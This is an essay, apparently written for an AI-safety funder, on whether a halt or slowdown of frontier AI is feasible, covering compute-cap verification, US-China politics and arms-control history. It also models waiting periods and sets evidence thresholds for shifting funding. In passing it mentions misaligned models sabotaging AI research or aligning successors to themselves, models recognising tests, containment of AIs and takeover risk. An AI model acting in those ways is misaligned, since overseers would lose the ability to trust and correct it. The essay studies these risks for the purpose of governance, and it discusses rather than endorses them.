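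Some Chinese developers seem to share IFP's view. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. He reportedly said that copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would make Claude difficult to surpass. He had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, although he may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

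#### A slowdown and a halt

ChinaTalk examines limits on what American developers can use and delays to their releases, and concludes that the United States could probably keep its lead under either. It does not examine a halt, which is a much harder case.

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two kinds of gap. The usual figure looks backward, to when American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. A decision to stop depends on the forward-looking gap, which is how long China would take to reach today's American level.

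If American developers stopped and Chinese developers did not, the Chinese developers could still learn from models already on sale and might catch up in about seven months. They would then have nobody to follow. Getting that far with only their own computing power would have taken them 13 or 14 months, so their progress might be slow for about six months before they moved ahead. This calculation is crude, and a laboratory with a strong model could use that model to speed up its own research.

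The first claim is therefore a weak objection to a modest American slowdown but a strong objection to an American halt lasting years. It does not apply to an agreement that binds both countries, provided each can tell whether the other is complying.

### Nobody could verify an agreement

Scher and colleagues propose capping any training run at 10²⁴ operations, unapproved runs at 10²², and chips outside a monitored facility at 16 H100s. To enforce these limits, members of the agreement would first have to find existing chips by combining sales records, mandatory reporting, power consumption data, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They would then track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because so few companies can make them. Finally, inspectors would check whether the chips in each facility were running existing models or training new ones. This would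 require ongoing physical access at first, though tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might later do some of the checking. The United States and China would each also run their own checks, so neither would have to rely on the other's word or on an international agency.

A quick calculation shows why the limit on chips is so low. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision commonly used in training, and might reach 40% of that in practice. At that rate, sixteen of them would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations and about five years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with a legal cluster could therefore train a small model without approval, but would struggle to break the outright ban.

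#### Hidden sites

A somewhat larger cluster could easily break it. About 320 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in three months. They would cost about $10 million at the price Scher and colleagues give, and would fit in an ordinary building that satellites would not pick out.

Training a frontier model in secret would be far harder. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Performing that many operations in three months would take about 160,000 H100s, and a site of that size would be very hard to hide.

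Smuggling gives a rough idea of how many chips might escape controls. 80,000 Hours reports that one network moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth of chips to China. That amount would buy about 5,000 H100s, enough to complete about 3% of Grok 4's training in three months. Under an agreement, Beijing would presumably help find such chips, but enforcement can also work without its help. After Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

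#### Better algorithms

Hidden sites become more dangerous as algorithms improve. Suppose the computing power needed to match Grok 4 halved every year despite the agreement. After five years, a secret project would need 5,000 chips instead of 160,000, about as many as that one smuggling network could have supplied. After ten years, it would need only about 160. Grok 4 is far from superintelligent, but the same improvements would also bring more capable systems within reach.

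How long the agreement could last therefore depends heavily on its ban on research that advances frontier AI, which is also the part inspectors would find hardest to check. They can look for a data centre's power use and cooling, but a researcher may need only a small computer to test a new idea. Scher and colleagues propose drawing on experience of restricting nuclear and chemical weapons research. They admit that new methods of developing AI could make the agreement less effective.

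The tools for monitoring chips are unfinished too. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recommends that government and industry build prototypes, test hardware and construct one fully verifiable data centre. These are early steps, so nobody could verify a strict agreement next month, but several years of well-funded work could change that, at least for large training runs. The second claim is right about the present and about research, but it understates how much people could learn about chips.

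### The political will is missing

Scher and colleagues accept this claim for the present. The public is more favourable to prevention than governments are. Roussel and colleagues cite a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and they report that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported this result. In 2023, about 60% backed the institute's proposed six-month pause. In a YouGov poll that year, 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction.

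The wording of the first question makes it easy to agree with. Few people would say that companies should build something before it is safe, and because the question says "until", people can agree even if they expect safety to take only a year. The institute's 64% also includes people who never wanted superhuman AI. As reported, the statement doesn't mention China or any downside of waiting. A better survey would ask separately whether the United States should stop if China might continue, and whether it should stop under an agreement that inspectors could check.

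#### What the employees asked for

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which calls for the means to slow AI progress, is notable mainly for its signatories. The 1,386 employees who signed it include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. Their careers and shares depend on AI progress, so they have less reason than most people to make that call.

But they asked the government only to help prepare tools for pacing, not to slow AI down now. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, wrote that this would work only internationally, and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. He signed partly to establish "common knowledge", meaning that people who support something know that others do too. This could matter to a company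 that would slow down if it knew its rivals would too.

Pacing could also be far milder than a halt. Fist and colleagues propose defining risky kinds of automated research in advance, then moving people and computing power to safer work if a company crosses a threshold. They note that AI might still improve much faster under this system than it does today. They also found that the letter itself offered no specific justification for its claims.

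#### Who is opposed

Trump has rejected a slowdown. His former AI adviser David Sacks argued that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts". But 80,000 Hours points out that Sacks also pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad, which would help China catch up. Roussel and colleagues recount that the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

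These objections are mostly about the United States stopping alone. An agreement with China would answer them in principle, but politicians who distrust China would still have to trust the inspections. Part of the third claim therefore depends on the second, and better verification could win some political support that campaigning can't.

At the end of 2026, the third claim is true of the American government, and nothing China has said publicly suggests that it would accept a halt either. The claim is much less clearly true of the American public.

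### Competition always defeats restraint

Vinge's claim is the broadest of the four, so one clear exception would refute it as a universal rule, and the Cold War is a good example.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against ballistic missiles to two sites each, and later to one. Both countries had the technology and a strong military reason to fear being second. The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. It survived a serious violation by the Soviet Union, which built a prohibited radar near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

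Large data centres, like missile defences, are expensive and easy to see from above. But neither side gave up much by limiting missile defences, which earned no money and which many experts doubted would work against a large attack. Limiting AI would mean giving up more, because AI companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year from a technology that plainly works.

The history of biological weapons suggests that limits on AI research could be hard to enforce. The United States renounced these weapons in 1969, and a treaty followed in 1972, but it had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for nearly two decades. Biological research resembles research on algorithms in that small groups can do it in buildings that look harmless, and much of it has peaceful uses. Many countries did give up biological weapons, but partly because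 generals did not find them very useful, and generals are unlikely to see superintelligence that way.

The hydrogen bomb fits Vinge's claim best. In 1949 a committee of scientists led by Robert Oppenheimer advised the US government against a crash programme to build one. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, and President Truman went ahead in January 1950 after his advisers told him the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb too. The Americans tested a full-scale device in 1952, and the Soviets tested a comparable design in 1955. The Soviets had already been working on the idea, so American restraint alone might not have stopped them.

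The hydrogen bomb is the case that looks most like a race to superintelligence. Each side expected a large advantage from the weapon, feared that the other was close, and had no way to check. But a state that believed superintelligence might escape control and kill both sides would have a reason to hold back that Truman lacked, because a hydrogen bomb would not do that.

The fourth claim is therefore false as a general law. The cases suggest that rivals can limit a technology when they can detect violations and don't expect to gain much by cheating. They may be able to detect large training runs, but whether they expect to gain much by cheating depends on how dangerous leaders believe superintelligence is.

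### Infeasible now, or infeasible after a shock

People who say prevention is infeasible usually mean that governments wouldn't agree to it today. A funder needs to know whether governments might agree to it before it is too late.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt has a 3% chance if nothing dramatic happens and a 25% chance after a serious accident that humanity survives. If there is a 40% chance of such an accident in time, the overall chance of a halt is 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 25%, or about 12%. Someone who looked only at current politics would estimate 3%, about a quarter of that.

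If a fiercer race cuts the chance of prevention without an accident from 3% to 1%, the overall chance falls only to about 11%. If it also makes governments less willing to stop after an accident, and cuts the chance of prevention in that case from 25% to 15%, the overall chance falls to about 7%. How leaders would react to an accident therefore matters far more than what they say now, and their current speeches are poor evidence of that reaction.

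Some shocks would have the opposite effect. DeepSeek's R1 frightened American politicians about China and made caution less popular. If a Chinese company released the world's best model, a halt might become harder to negotiate even though the danger had grown.

Smith concedes part of this, since he thinks people could bring about a slowdown if they were scared enough. He rules out only a complete halt. But beyond Vinge's general argument, he gives no evidence that a halt is impossible even though a slowdown is possible.

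### Which claims the race indicators can test

The indicators are most relevant to the first claim. Capital expenditure helps show the American advantage in computing, and a Chinese decision to pool chips in one project would show that the advantage was shrinking. Chinese developers' reaction to an American slowdown would test the claim better than any estimate based on past progress.

The indicators are partly relevant to the third claim, since they show something about governments' current positions but little about what would change them. They are barely relevant to the second claim. Spending shows roughly how many chips an inspector would have to find, but whether inspections work is an engineering question. The indicators are irrelevant to the fourth claim, because more evidence that countries are racing now can't show that races never end in restraint.

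So a record year of data-centre spending should, at most, lower confidence that the parties will stop voluntarily and soon. It does not make prevention impossible in any of the four senses.

### How doubt can make itself true

If legislators and funders think a halt is impossible, legislators won't draft one and funders won't pay for verification research. Without that research, inspectors will have no reliable tools, and sceptics can correctly say that nobody could verify an agreement. The same belief can draw companies into the race. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has suggested he joined because the race would happen even without him. If several developers reason this way, each adds to the race that the others consider inevitable. In a trust game, a player who expects its rival to race does best to race too.

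The belief is also hard to disprove if its holders never say what would change their minds. Amodei wrote in September that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, so he wants the lead to be as large as possible. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She says they look past the measured gap to China's other supposed advantages, such as its electricity or its engineers. But electricity can't replace missing chips, and of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

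Optimism would not remove the real obstacles, such as a country trying to hide chips so it can cheat. But it is reasonable to ask anyone who calls prevention infeasible what lead in the race, standard of inspection or event would make it feasible. Funding trials of chip monitoring would also test part of the claim directly. A few successes would weaken it, and if well-funded trials kept failing, sceptics would have much better evidence than they have now.

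## Weighing a slowdown that buys time for alignment

A delay can help even if it never becomes a ban. If researchers have longer to study each generation of models, the chance that alignment succeeds, a, may rise even while the chance that prevention holds, p, stays close to zero. A funder who has given up on a halt may therefore still want to pay for political work, but that work is worthwhile only if the resulting rules gain enough time to be useful and somebody uses it for alignment research.

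### Ways to slow down

A waiting period limits the use of new models in building the next ones. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to much more capable frontier models, and a government agency could extend it. The AI Futures Project has suggested a stricter version, in which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A misaligned model then could not sabotage that research, or align its successor to itself, until nine months after it finished training. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, and the project thinks they could learn to do this.

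A cap on compute restricts research more directly. Besides the 25% minimum for published safety research, the AI Futures Project suggests making companies spend at least 70% of their computing on serving outside customers, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. A company could get around this by having an outside firm generate training data, so the rules would also ban buying AI-generated data and training on customers' data. The blogger felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* instead proposes a hard cap on total research computing, a progressive tax below the cap, and a limit on single training runs in case somebody evades the other two.

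Safety requirements can instead apply when a model reaches a dangerous capability. The company would then have to stop making the model more powerful until it could show the model was under control. This wastes little time if the evidence is good. But as Rodriguez points out, models can often tell when researchers are testing them, and by the time a requirement applies, the model already exists and somebody could steal it.

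The AI Futures Project proposed limiting the existential risk each company may create, for example to 1% a month, which would reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. The project considered this the best system in principle because it would slow companies most in the later, more dangerous stages. By December, though, Lifland preferred caps on research computing for the time being.

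Delaying a release probably does the least to slow research, because the company can keep using the model internally. Fist and Khan warn in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that a growing gap between internal and public models could give one company a great deal of power. A release delay can still give defenders time to fix software flaws before attackers get the model. A waiting period before the company's own researchers can use a new model to build the next one could reverse the gap, since the public might get the model first.

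### How much time the rules gain

The AI Futures Project has modelled how much two waiting periods would delay two milestones.

| Policy | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |

These figures are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland also calls the assumptions behind the longer wait generous. That wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, whereas Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The 14-day figures assume the wait lasts throughout takeoff, the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, but Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment. The project advocates a much stronger slowdown, so it has some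 reason to find that mild measures achieve little.

Even the 14-day wait gains far more time than Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, which gains two or three days. This is probably because the wait slows the search for better algorithms each time a better model arrives, while that search continues during a pretraining delay.

A large cut in research computing could gain years. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a tenfold cut would make takeoff about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The comparison is with a company whose computing stays constant. Progress initially slows tenfold, then partly recovers as researchers continue to find better algorithms. In symbols, the slowdown N works out as:

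N = (f × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

Here f is how much the cut slows research into better software, and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If f is 4 and β is 1, for example, N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3.

The proposed 70% and 25% minimums would amount to a cut of roughly this size. Anthropic's share for research and internal use would fall from 66% to 5%, a 13-fold cut. The cut would be nearly sevenfold if the safety research advanced capabilities as much as another 5% share would, as the AI Futures Project assumes. In the project's example, going from AI that automates all coding to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything takes 18 months at full speed. At a sixth of the speed, it would take nine years.

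*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses another model, in which halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. But it assumes that better software alone can't cause runaway progress, which is one of the main things a slowdown is supposed to guard against.

### The plan for 2040

The AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence to about 2040 depends on a deal between the United States and China, because no country could safely spend nine years on takeoff with a rival seven months behind. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, summarises it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and bring existing ones under inspection, much as in the halt that Scher and colleagues propose. The planners expect to find 98.5% of existing chips.

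From the early 2030s, both governments would gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would pause at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and AIs at that level would work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres. The safety case rests mainly on containing the AIs rather than trusting them. Containment would not work on a superintelligence, so nobody would build one until researchers were very confident about alignment, perhaps around 2040.

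The planners don't want to go much slower, mainly because they expect the deal to collapse eventually. Alexander gives the example of New START, a nuclear treaty that lapsed in 2026. A country might also use the hidden 1.5% of chips to build a dangerous AI, though the planners think this would take more than a decade.

In the scenario, the American government makes only good decisions. China follows its own interests and agrees to the slowdown partly because it is losing the race and would gain from a tie. Trump has rejected far milder measures, so the plan is more useful as a description of what a long slowdown would require than as a forecast.

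If negotiations fail, the project's fallback is Plan B, in which the United States would advance only as fast as it must to keep China from winning, and would also try to slow China down. The project also lists the halt that Scher and colleagues proposed as Plan S, and the AI Futures Project has said that Plan S might even be better than Plan A.

### What a delay is worth

A simple formula helps compare these delays:

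Value = (months gained × rise in a per month) − cost of waiting

Suppose each extra month raises *a* by 0.5 percentage points if researchers use it well, and waiting does harm equivalent to 0.1 points a month. The 60 to 90 day wait adds roughly four months before AI automates most white-collar work. If researchers use those months well, the delay is worth 4 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.1 = 1.6 points. If companies use them for something else, *a* doesn't rise and the delay is worth −0.4 points.

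The rise of 0.5 points is invented, but the figure of 0.1 points for a month's delay has a rough basis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that without superintelligence, most people alive today will die within a few decades, and many much sooner. About five million people die each month, or 0.06% of the world's population. If superintelligence would have saved them all, a month's delay would lose about as many lives as a 0.06-point rise in the risk of human extinction. A figure of 0.1 leaves some room for other losses. Someone who also counts future generations should use a lower figure.

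The table gives the value of three delays in percentage points. For the ten-year delay, the rise in *a* averages only 0.25 points a month, because researchers would probably make the easier gains first.

| Delay | All the time used | Half used | None used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 months | 1.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 10 years | 18 | 3 | −12 |

A long delay is riskier because researchers must use more of it to break even. At these rates, they must use a fifth of the four-month delay but two-fifths of the ten-year delay. This supports Fist and Khan's proposal to move resources to safer work, in which they include defences against misuse and spreading the benefits of existing AI. The proposed minimum for published safety research has a similar purpose.

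The timing of a delay also matters. If it came late in takeoff, when AIs could do much of the alignment research, each month might raise *a* by 2 points instead of 0.5. Four such months would be worth 7.6 points. This is an argument against pausing too early, and felipecalerof adds that an early pause might not add any time to the critical period. A cap that governments can tighten or loosen would let them respond as they learn when that period is.

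The early pause that Lifland wants could still be worth far more than the formula implies if it led to a deal with China, because a deal would gain years. But if China ignored the pause, the United States would have used up some of its lead before it needed the time most.

### A sudden jump afterwards

*We're Not Ready* warns that better hardware would make AI jump ahead once a pause ended. Opponents of a pause raised the same worry in 2023. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years. The opponents also argued that alignment research depends on feedback. During a pause, researchers could test their ideas only on existing models, and would then face much stronger ones all at once.

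AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* replies that a jump happens only if the limits end suddenly (or somebody evades them) and progress can largely catch up with where it would have been. Raising the cap gradually avoids a sudden end. Whether progress could catch up is uncertain, because developers who have missed years of large experiments may not know how to make the best use of the new chips.

The hardware part of the objection is weak against short delays. At the same rate of improvement, a dollar would buy only about 10% more computing power after four months, although companies would also have bought more chips. The objection is much stronger against a ten-year plan. *AI 2040* lets computing power grow while holding back better algorithms, so if the deal collapsed, developers would have many chips and probably some easy algorithmic improvements left to find. One critic in the comments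 on the plan wants penalties for sharing AI research as well. Someone replying on the project's behalf objects that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

The argument about feedback is partly right. As models have improved, their ability to recognise tests has become a serious problem, and researchers limited to the models of 2023 would have learned much less about it. But this favours slowing down over stopping, because a slowdown would still let researchers study new models and give them longer with each one.

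### Careful developers fall behind

A careful company that voluntarily slows down falls behind its rivals, and the same pause sets it back further as AI takes over more of the research. Today, a company that pauses for a month falls about a month behind. Rodriguez describes a future in which a rival's AIs do several months' worth of research in that month and improve at research as they work. The company that cared most about safety would then have less influence over how anyone built superintelligence.

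Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, therefore want any rules to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious companies and countries. A law that applies the same limit to every American frontier developer would largely avoid this within the United States. It wouldn't bind Chinese companies, but the AI Futures Project expects it to slow them somewhat because they would have less to copy or steal.

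The kind of limit also matters, because a fixed ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets everyone else catch up, while a requirement to reserve a minimum share of computing for customers and safety research applies to every company at once. Such a requirement also gives a government less opportunity to punish a company it dislikes than a system based on assessors' judgement would. The objection is therefore strong against voluntary delays but much weaker against a well-designed law.

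### Mild rules could displace stronger ones

Legislators who pass a 60-day waiting period may feel they have dealt with the problem. The AI Futures Project has a related worry that the risk assessments it proposes, if run badly, "could crowd out other harder-to-game approaches".

Even a small drop in p can cancel the gain from a delay. In the earlier case of a fierce race where the chance of prevention can still change, p is 0.15 and a is 0.20. A four-month delay that raises a by 2 points adds 1.7 points to the chance of a good outcome, or 1.3 after subtracting the harm from waiting. Passing the mild law would cancel that gain if it lowered p from 15% to about 13.4%.

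Amodei answers that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. Mowshowitz strongly agrees. A mild law could also make a stronger one easier to pass, because it would train auditors and make companies report what they are doing. Campaigners can judge a bill partly by whether it lets an agency lengthen the wait without returning to Congress, and whether it blocks stricter state laws. A bill that froze the wait at 60 days and overrode stricter state laws could easily do more harm than good.

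### When the race gets fiercer

A fiercer race makes both a slowdown and a halt harder to achieve. A slowdown should be easier to pass than a halt, because companies can keep selling and improving their models. One country can also start a slowdown alone. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation, though still fairly pessimistic in absolute terms. A halt lasting many years would need other countries to join.

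But a slowdown gives companies more opportunity to cheat than a complete pause does. Under a complete pause, the AI Futures Project would let companies use their computing only to serve outside customers, which is fairly simple to check. Under a partial limit, auditors have to separate permitted research from forbidden research, and a company afraid of losing has a strong incentive to pass off forbidden research as permitted. It may also spend a waiting period preparing the next training run instead of studying its current model.

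Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fiercer race cuts the chance of passing a four-month delay from 40% to 25%, and that researchers use only half of the delay instead of all of it. The expected value of campaigning for the delay then falls from 0.64 points to 0.15, or by about three-quarters, mostly because companies waste half the time. If the same race cuts the chance of a halt from 10% to 4%, campaigning for the halt loses a smaller share of its value, 60%, although the halt is still far less likely to pass. In a fierce race, campaigners may therefore gain more from a requirement to spend the delay on safety research than from a longer delay.

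## Setting thresholds for moving resources

A threshold rule sets in advance what evidence would lead a funder to move money, and how much. Without one, a funder who suspects that prevention advocacy no longer achieves anything might drop it after one discouraging month in Washington, or keep paying for years out of loyalty to the people involved. The worked example here moves resources from prevention to alignment, but the same steps work in the other direction.

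### The break-even probability

The first step is to state a hypothesis that evidence could count against. "Prevention is hopeless" is too vague. In the model's two fierce races, a further unit of campaigning raises the chance of a halt by 1.5 percentage points if prevention is still movable, and by 0.4 points if it is nearly immovable. The hypothesis is that prevention is nearly immovable. The model gave these values for a unit of effort:

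| Case | Prevention | Alignment | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still movable | 0.0120 | 0.0102 | Prevention, by 0.0018 |
| Nearly immovable | 0.0028 | 0.0143 | Alignment, by 0.0115 |

Let q be the probability that prevention is nearly immovable. A funder who doesn't know which case is real can average the two, weighting each by its probability:

Value of prevention = 0.0120(1 − q) + 0.0028q

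Value of alignment = 0.0102(1 − q) + 0.0143q

The two are equal when q is about 0.14. Above that, the next unit should go to alignment.

A funder who starts with q at 0.10 has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The odds at the break-even point are 0.157, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.157/0.111, or about 1.4, would bring the funder to that point. An event that is 70% likely if prevention is nearly immovable and 50% likely if it is movable has about that ratio.

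Moving resources out of prevention can make sense even when we are still 86% sure that campaigning works, because staying when prevention is nearly immovable loses 0.0115 per unit, while leaving when it is movable loses only 0.0018. Dividing the smaller loss by the larger gives the break-even odds that prevention is nearly immovable.

### How fragile the answer is

The table changes one input, the gain in p from a unit of campaigning when prevention is movable, and keeps everything else the same.

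| Gain in p if movable | Break-even q | Likelihood ratio needed from a 10% start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.014 | 8% | None, because alignment is already ahead |
| 0.015 | 14% | 1.4 |
| 0.016 | 19% | 2.0 |
| 0.020 | 34% | 4.6 |

Nobody can measure the effect of campaigning to within a tenth of a percentage point, yet an error of that size can change whether the funder should already have moved its resources. The inputs for the case where prevention is nearly immovable matter much less. If campaigning achieved nothing in that case, the break-even point would fall only from 14% to 11%.

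A mistake near the break-even point does little harm. With q at 20%, alignment is ahead by less than 0.001 per unit, or about 8%. A funder who moved resources every time q crossed 14% would disrupt many organisations for very little benefit. A good rule should therefore require stronger evidence than the simple calculation does.

### Choosing the observations

The two hypotheses differ on what campaigning achieves, so the results of campaigns are the most useful evidence. An advocacy group could list 40 congressional offices it wants to visit, visit 20 chosen at random, and compare how many offices in each half sponsor a relevant bill within a year. The percentages below are guesses, and a funder should replace them with its own before any results arrive.

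| Observation | Chance if nearly immovable | Chance if movable | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices that campaigners visited sponsor no more bills than the others | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| No congressional committee votes on a halt within six months of another incident like the Hugging Face attack | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| The United States and China propose no verified limits on training by the end of 2027 | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 0.25 |
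| The largest builders spend more on data centres in 2027 than in 2026 | 95% | 92% | 1.03 | 0.6 |

The second row counts only if such an incident occurs. News about the race itself should barely affect this decision because, as the last row shows, companies would probably spend more whether or not campaigning worked.

A disappointing result in the first row alone would raise q from 10% to 15%, just past the break-even point. Under the simple rule, the funder would then abandon prevention because one small trial found no effect. Disappointing results in all of the first three rows have a combined ratio of about 2.9 and would raise q to 24%.

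### Two boundaries instead of one

Statisticians faced a similar problem when factories had to decide whether to accept a batch of goods after inspecting only some of them. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, proposed deciding after each item whether to accept the batch, reject it or, if the evidence was still too weak for either, inspect another item. The inspector chooses beforehand how much risk to tolerate of accepting a bad batch and of rejecting a good one.

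The funder could mistakenly leave prevention when it is movable or stay when it is nearly immovable. The first mistake loses much less per unit, so the funder might accept a 25% risk of it but only a 10% risk of the second. The funder should then leave in 90% of cases where prevention is nearly immovable and 25% of cases where it is movable, which gives an upper boundary of 0.90/0.25, or 3.6. The funder stays in the remaining 10% and 75% of cases, so the lower boundary is 0.10/0.75, or about 0.13.

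As observations come in, the funder multiplies their likelihood ratios together. If the product reaches 3.6, which takes q from 10% to 29%, the funder leaves. If it falls to 0.13, which takes q to 1.5%, the funder can safely make long grants for prevention. In between, the funder keeps its current split and waits for more evidence. It would still be waiting after the three discouraging results in the table.

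A single threshold of 1.4 would protect much less against bad luck. If prevention is movable, the chance that the product ever reaches a given threshold is at most one divided by that threshold, however often the funder checks. With a threshold of 1.4, the chance of a false alarm could therefore be up to 71%.

Two features of the AI case don't fit Wald's method well. First, an accident that killed people could, within days, make legislators willing to act, whereas a batch of goods doesn't change while someone inspects it. The rule should name such events in advance, and after one happens, the funder should set a new starting probability instead of adding to the old evidence. Second, the evidence might stay between the boundaries until it is too late to matter. A final date solves this. If neither boundary has been reached by then, the funder decides using its current q and the cost of moving.

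### Leaving and coming back

*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) studies a firm that must pay to enter a market and pay again to leave it. If the price of its product moves unpredictably, the firm should enter at a fairly high price and leave only at a much lower one. Between these prices, it should keep doing what it is already doing. The gap is significant even if the costs of entering and leaving are small. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) uses similar reasoning to explain why real firms often run losses for long periods before closing. Dixit and Robert Pindyck later wrote a textbook about such irreversible choices.

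A funder also loses some effectiveness by moving resources, because staff lose contacts and new grantees need time to become useful. If resources permanently lose 10% of their effect when they move, leaving prevention is worthwhile only when q is above 22%, and returning only when q is below 5%. If the loss is 25%, leaving is worthwhile only when q is above 36%, and returning never is, because prevention's advantage in the movable case is too small to make up for the loss. The loss is probably greater for people than for money, so an organisation should usually change what it hires for before it retrains its current lobbyists.

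These figures count only the direct cost of moving. Dixit's firms also gain by waiting for information, which would widen the gap between the thresholds further. The upper threshold of 29% includes some margin for this, so a reasonable rule for money might be to leave at 29% and return at 5%.

Returning would take much stronger evidence than most funders would expect. With q at 29%, the funder would need evidence about eight times as likely if prevention is movable as if it is not. A committee vote on a halt has a ratio of 0.25 in the table, so it would lower q only to 9%. If the United States and China also proposed verified limits for separate reasons, q would fall to about 2%, and the funder should return.

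However, Weeds (1999) found in *'Reverse Hysteresis'* that if nobody can predict when research will succeed, a firm may do best to give up a project quickly, sometimes while it still expects a profit. A funder that is slow to leave alignment as a whole can still end a stalled alignment project quickly.

### How much to move

A small donor can move everything at once, but a large foundation has to allow for diminishing returns. Suppose each doubling of spending on a given strategy adds a fixed amount to the chance of a good outcome, and the values in the first table apply when both strategies receive equal funding. The best split is then proportional to those values.

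| q | Share for prevention | Share for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 49% |
| 29% | 45% | 55% |
| 50% | 38% | 62% |
| 90% | 21% | 79% |

Crossing the upper boundary would therefore move only about six cents of each dollar, so an error in q would do less harm than if crossing meant leaving prevention entirely. Even if the funder were certain that prevention was nearly immovable, this calculation would still give prevention 16% of the budget.

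Another reason to keep a minimum in each strategy is that capacity is slow to rebuild once lost. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) points out that organisations need time to expand, hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. Replacing an organisation that has closed would take even longer. When Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety more than a decade ago, the field was so small that the funder mainly had to pay for training programmes and new research centres, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

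The MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security shows the risks of leaving a field. It was the largest foundation still funding this work when it ended its nuclear programme in 2024, after about $100 million of grants from 2015 to 2020 and a final three-year programme of roughly $30 million. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) found that it had left "at a sensitive moment", with global risks rising. The final programme gave ten core organisations money partly to help them find other funders, but fewer than half found any replacement funding. The foundation's staff concluded that a funder should plan its exit from the start and communicate it clearly.

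It is better to define the minimum as what must still exist the day after an accident than as a percentage. For prevention, that might be a small team with an up-to-date draft bill, contacts in Congress, and working trials of chip monitoring. For alignment, it might be several experienced research groups with access to frontier models.

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* counts eight conditions that must all hold for Google's 2025 safety plan to work. If each had a 90% chance and they were independent, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43%. Spending the whole budget on one strategy has the same weakness, while splitting it between the two can still help if one fails.

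### Rules already in use

Published rules vary widely in how clearly they identify a trigger and a judge.

Lifland explains that the AI Futures Project would turn to its fallback plan "if, and only if" talks with China failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless. This is clearer than most political positions because it requires two named conditions. But it doesn't say when the talks would count as having failed, or what would show that China was determined to race. Supporters of a deal could keep asking for another month, and opponents could cite any new Chinese data centre as evidence of racing. The project wants the United States to pause during the talks, so the US lead of about seven months could disappear while people argued over whether the talks had failed. A usable version would set a deadline shorter than the lead and specify what would count as evidence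 of China's determination to race, such as refusing inspections that the United States had already accepted.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic itself would judge whether its beliefs had changed, and it would lose money by stopping. Amodei argues in the same essay that the size of the risk depends on developers' choices, so he could blame almost any accident on a bad choice without concluding that safe AI was impossible. The promise would be more useful if he named a result that would change his mind and if the company's embedded evaluators could announce that it had occurred.

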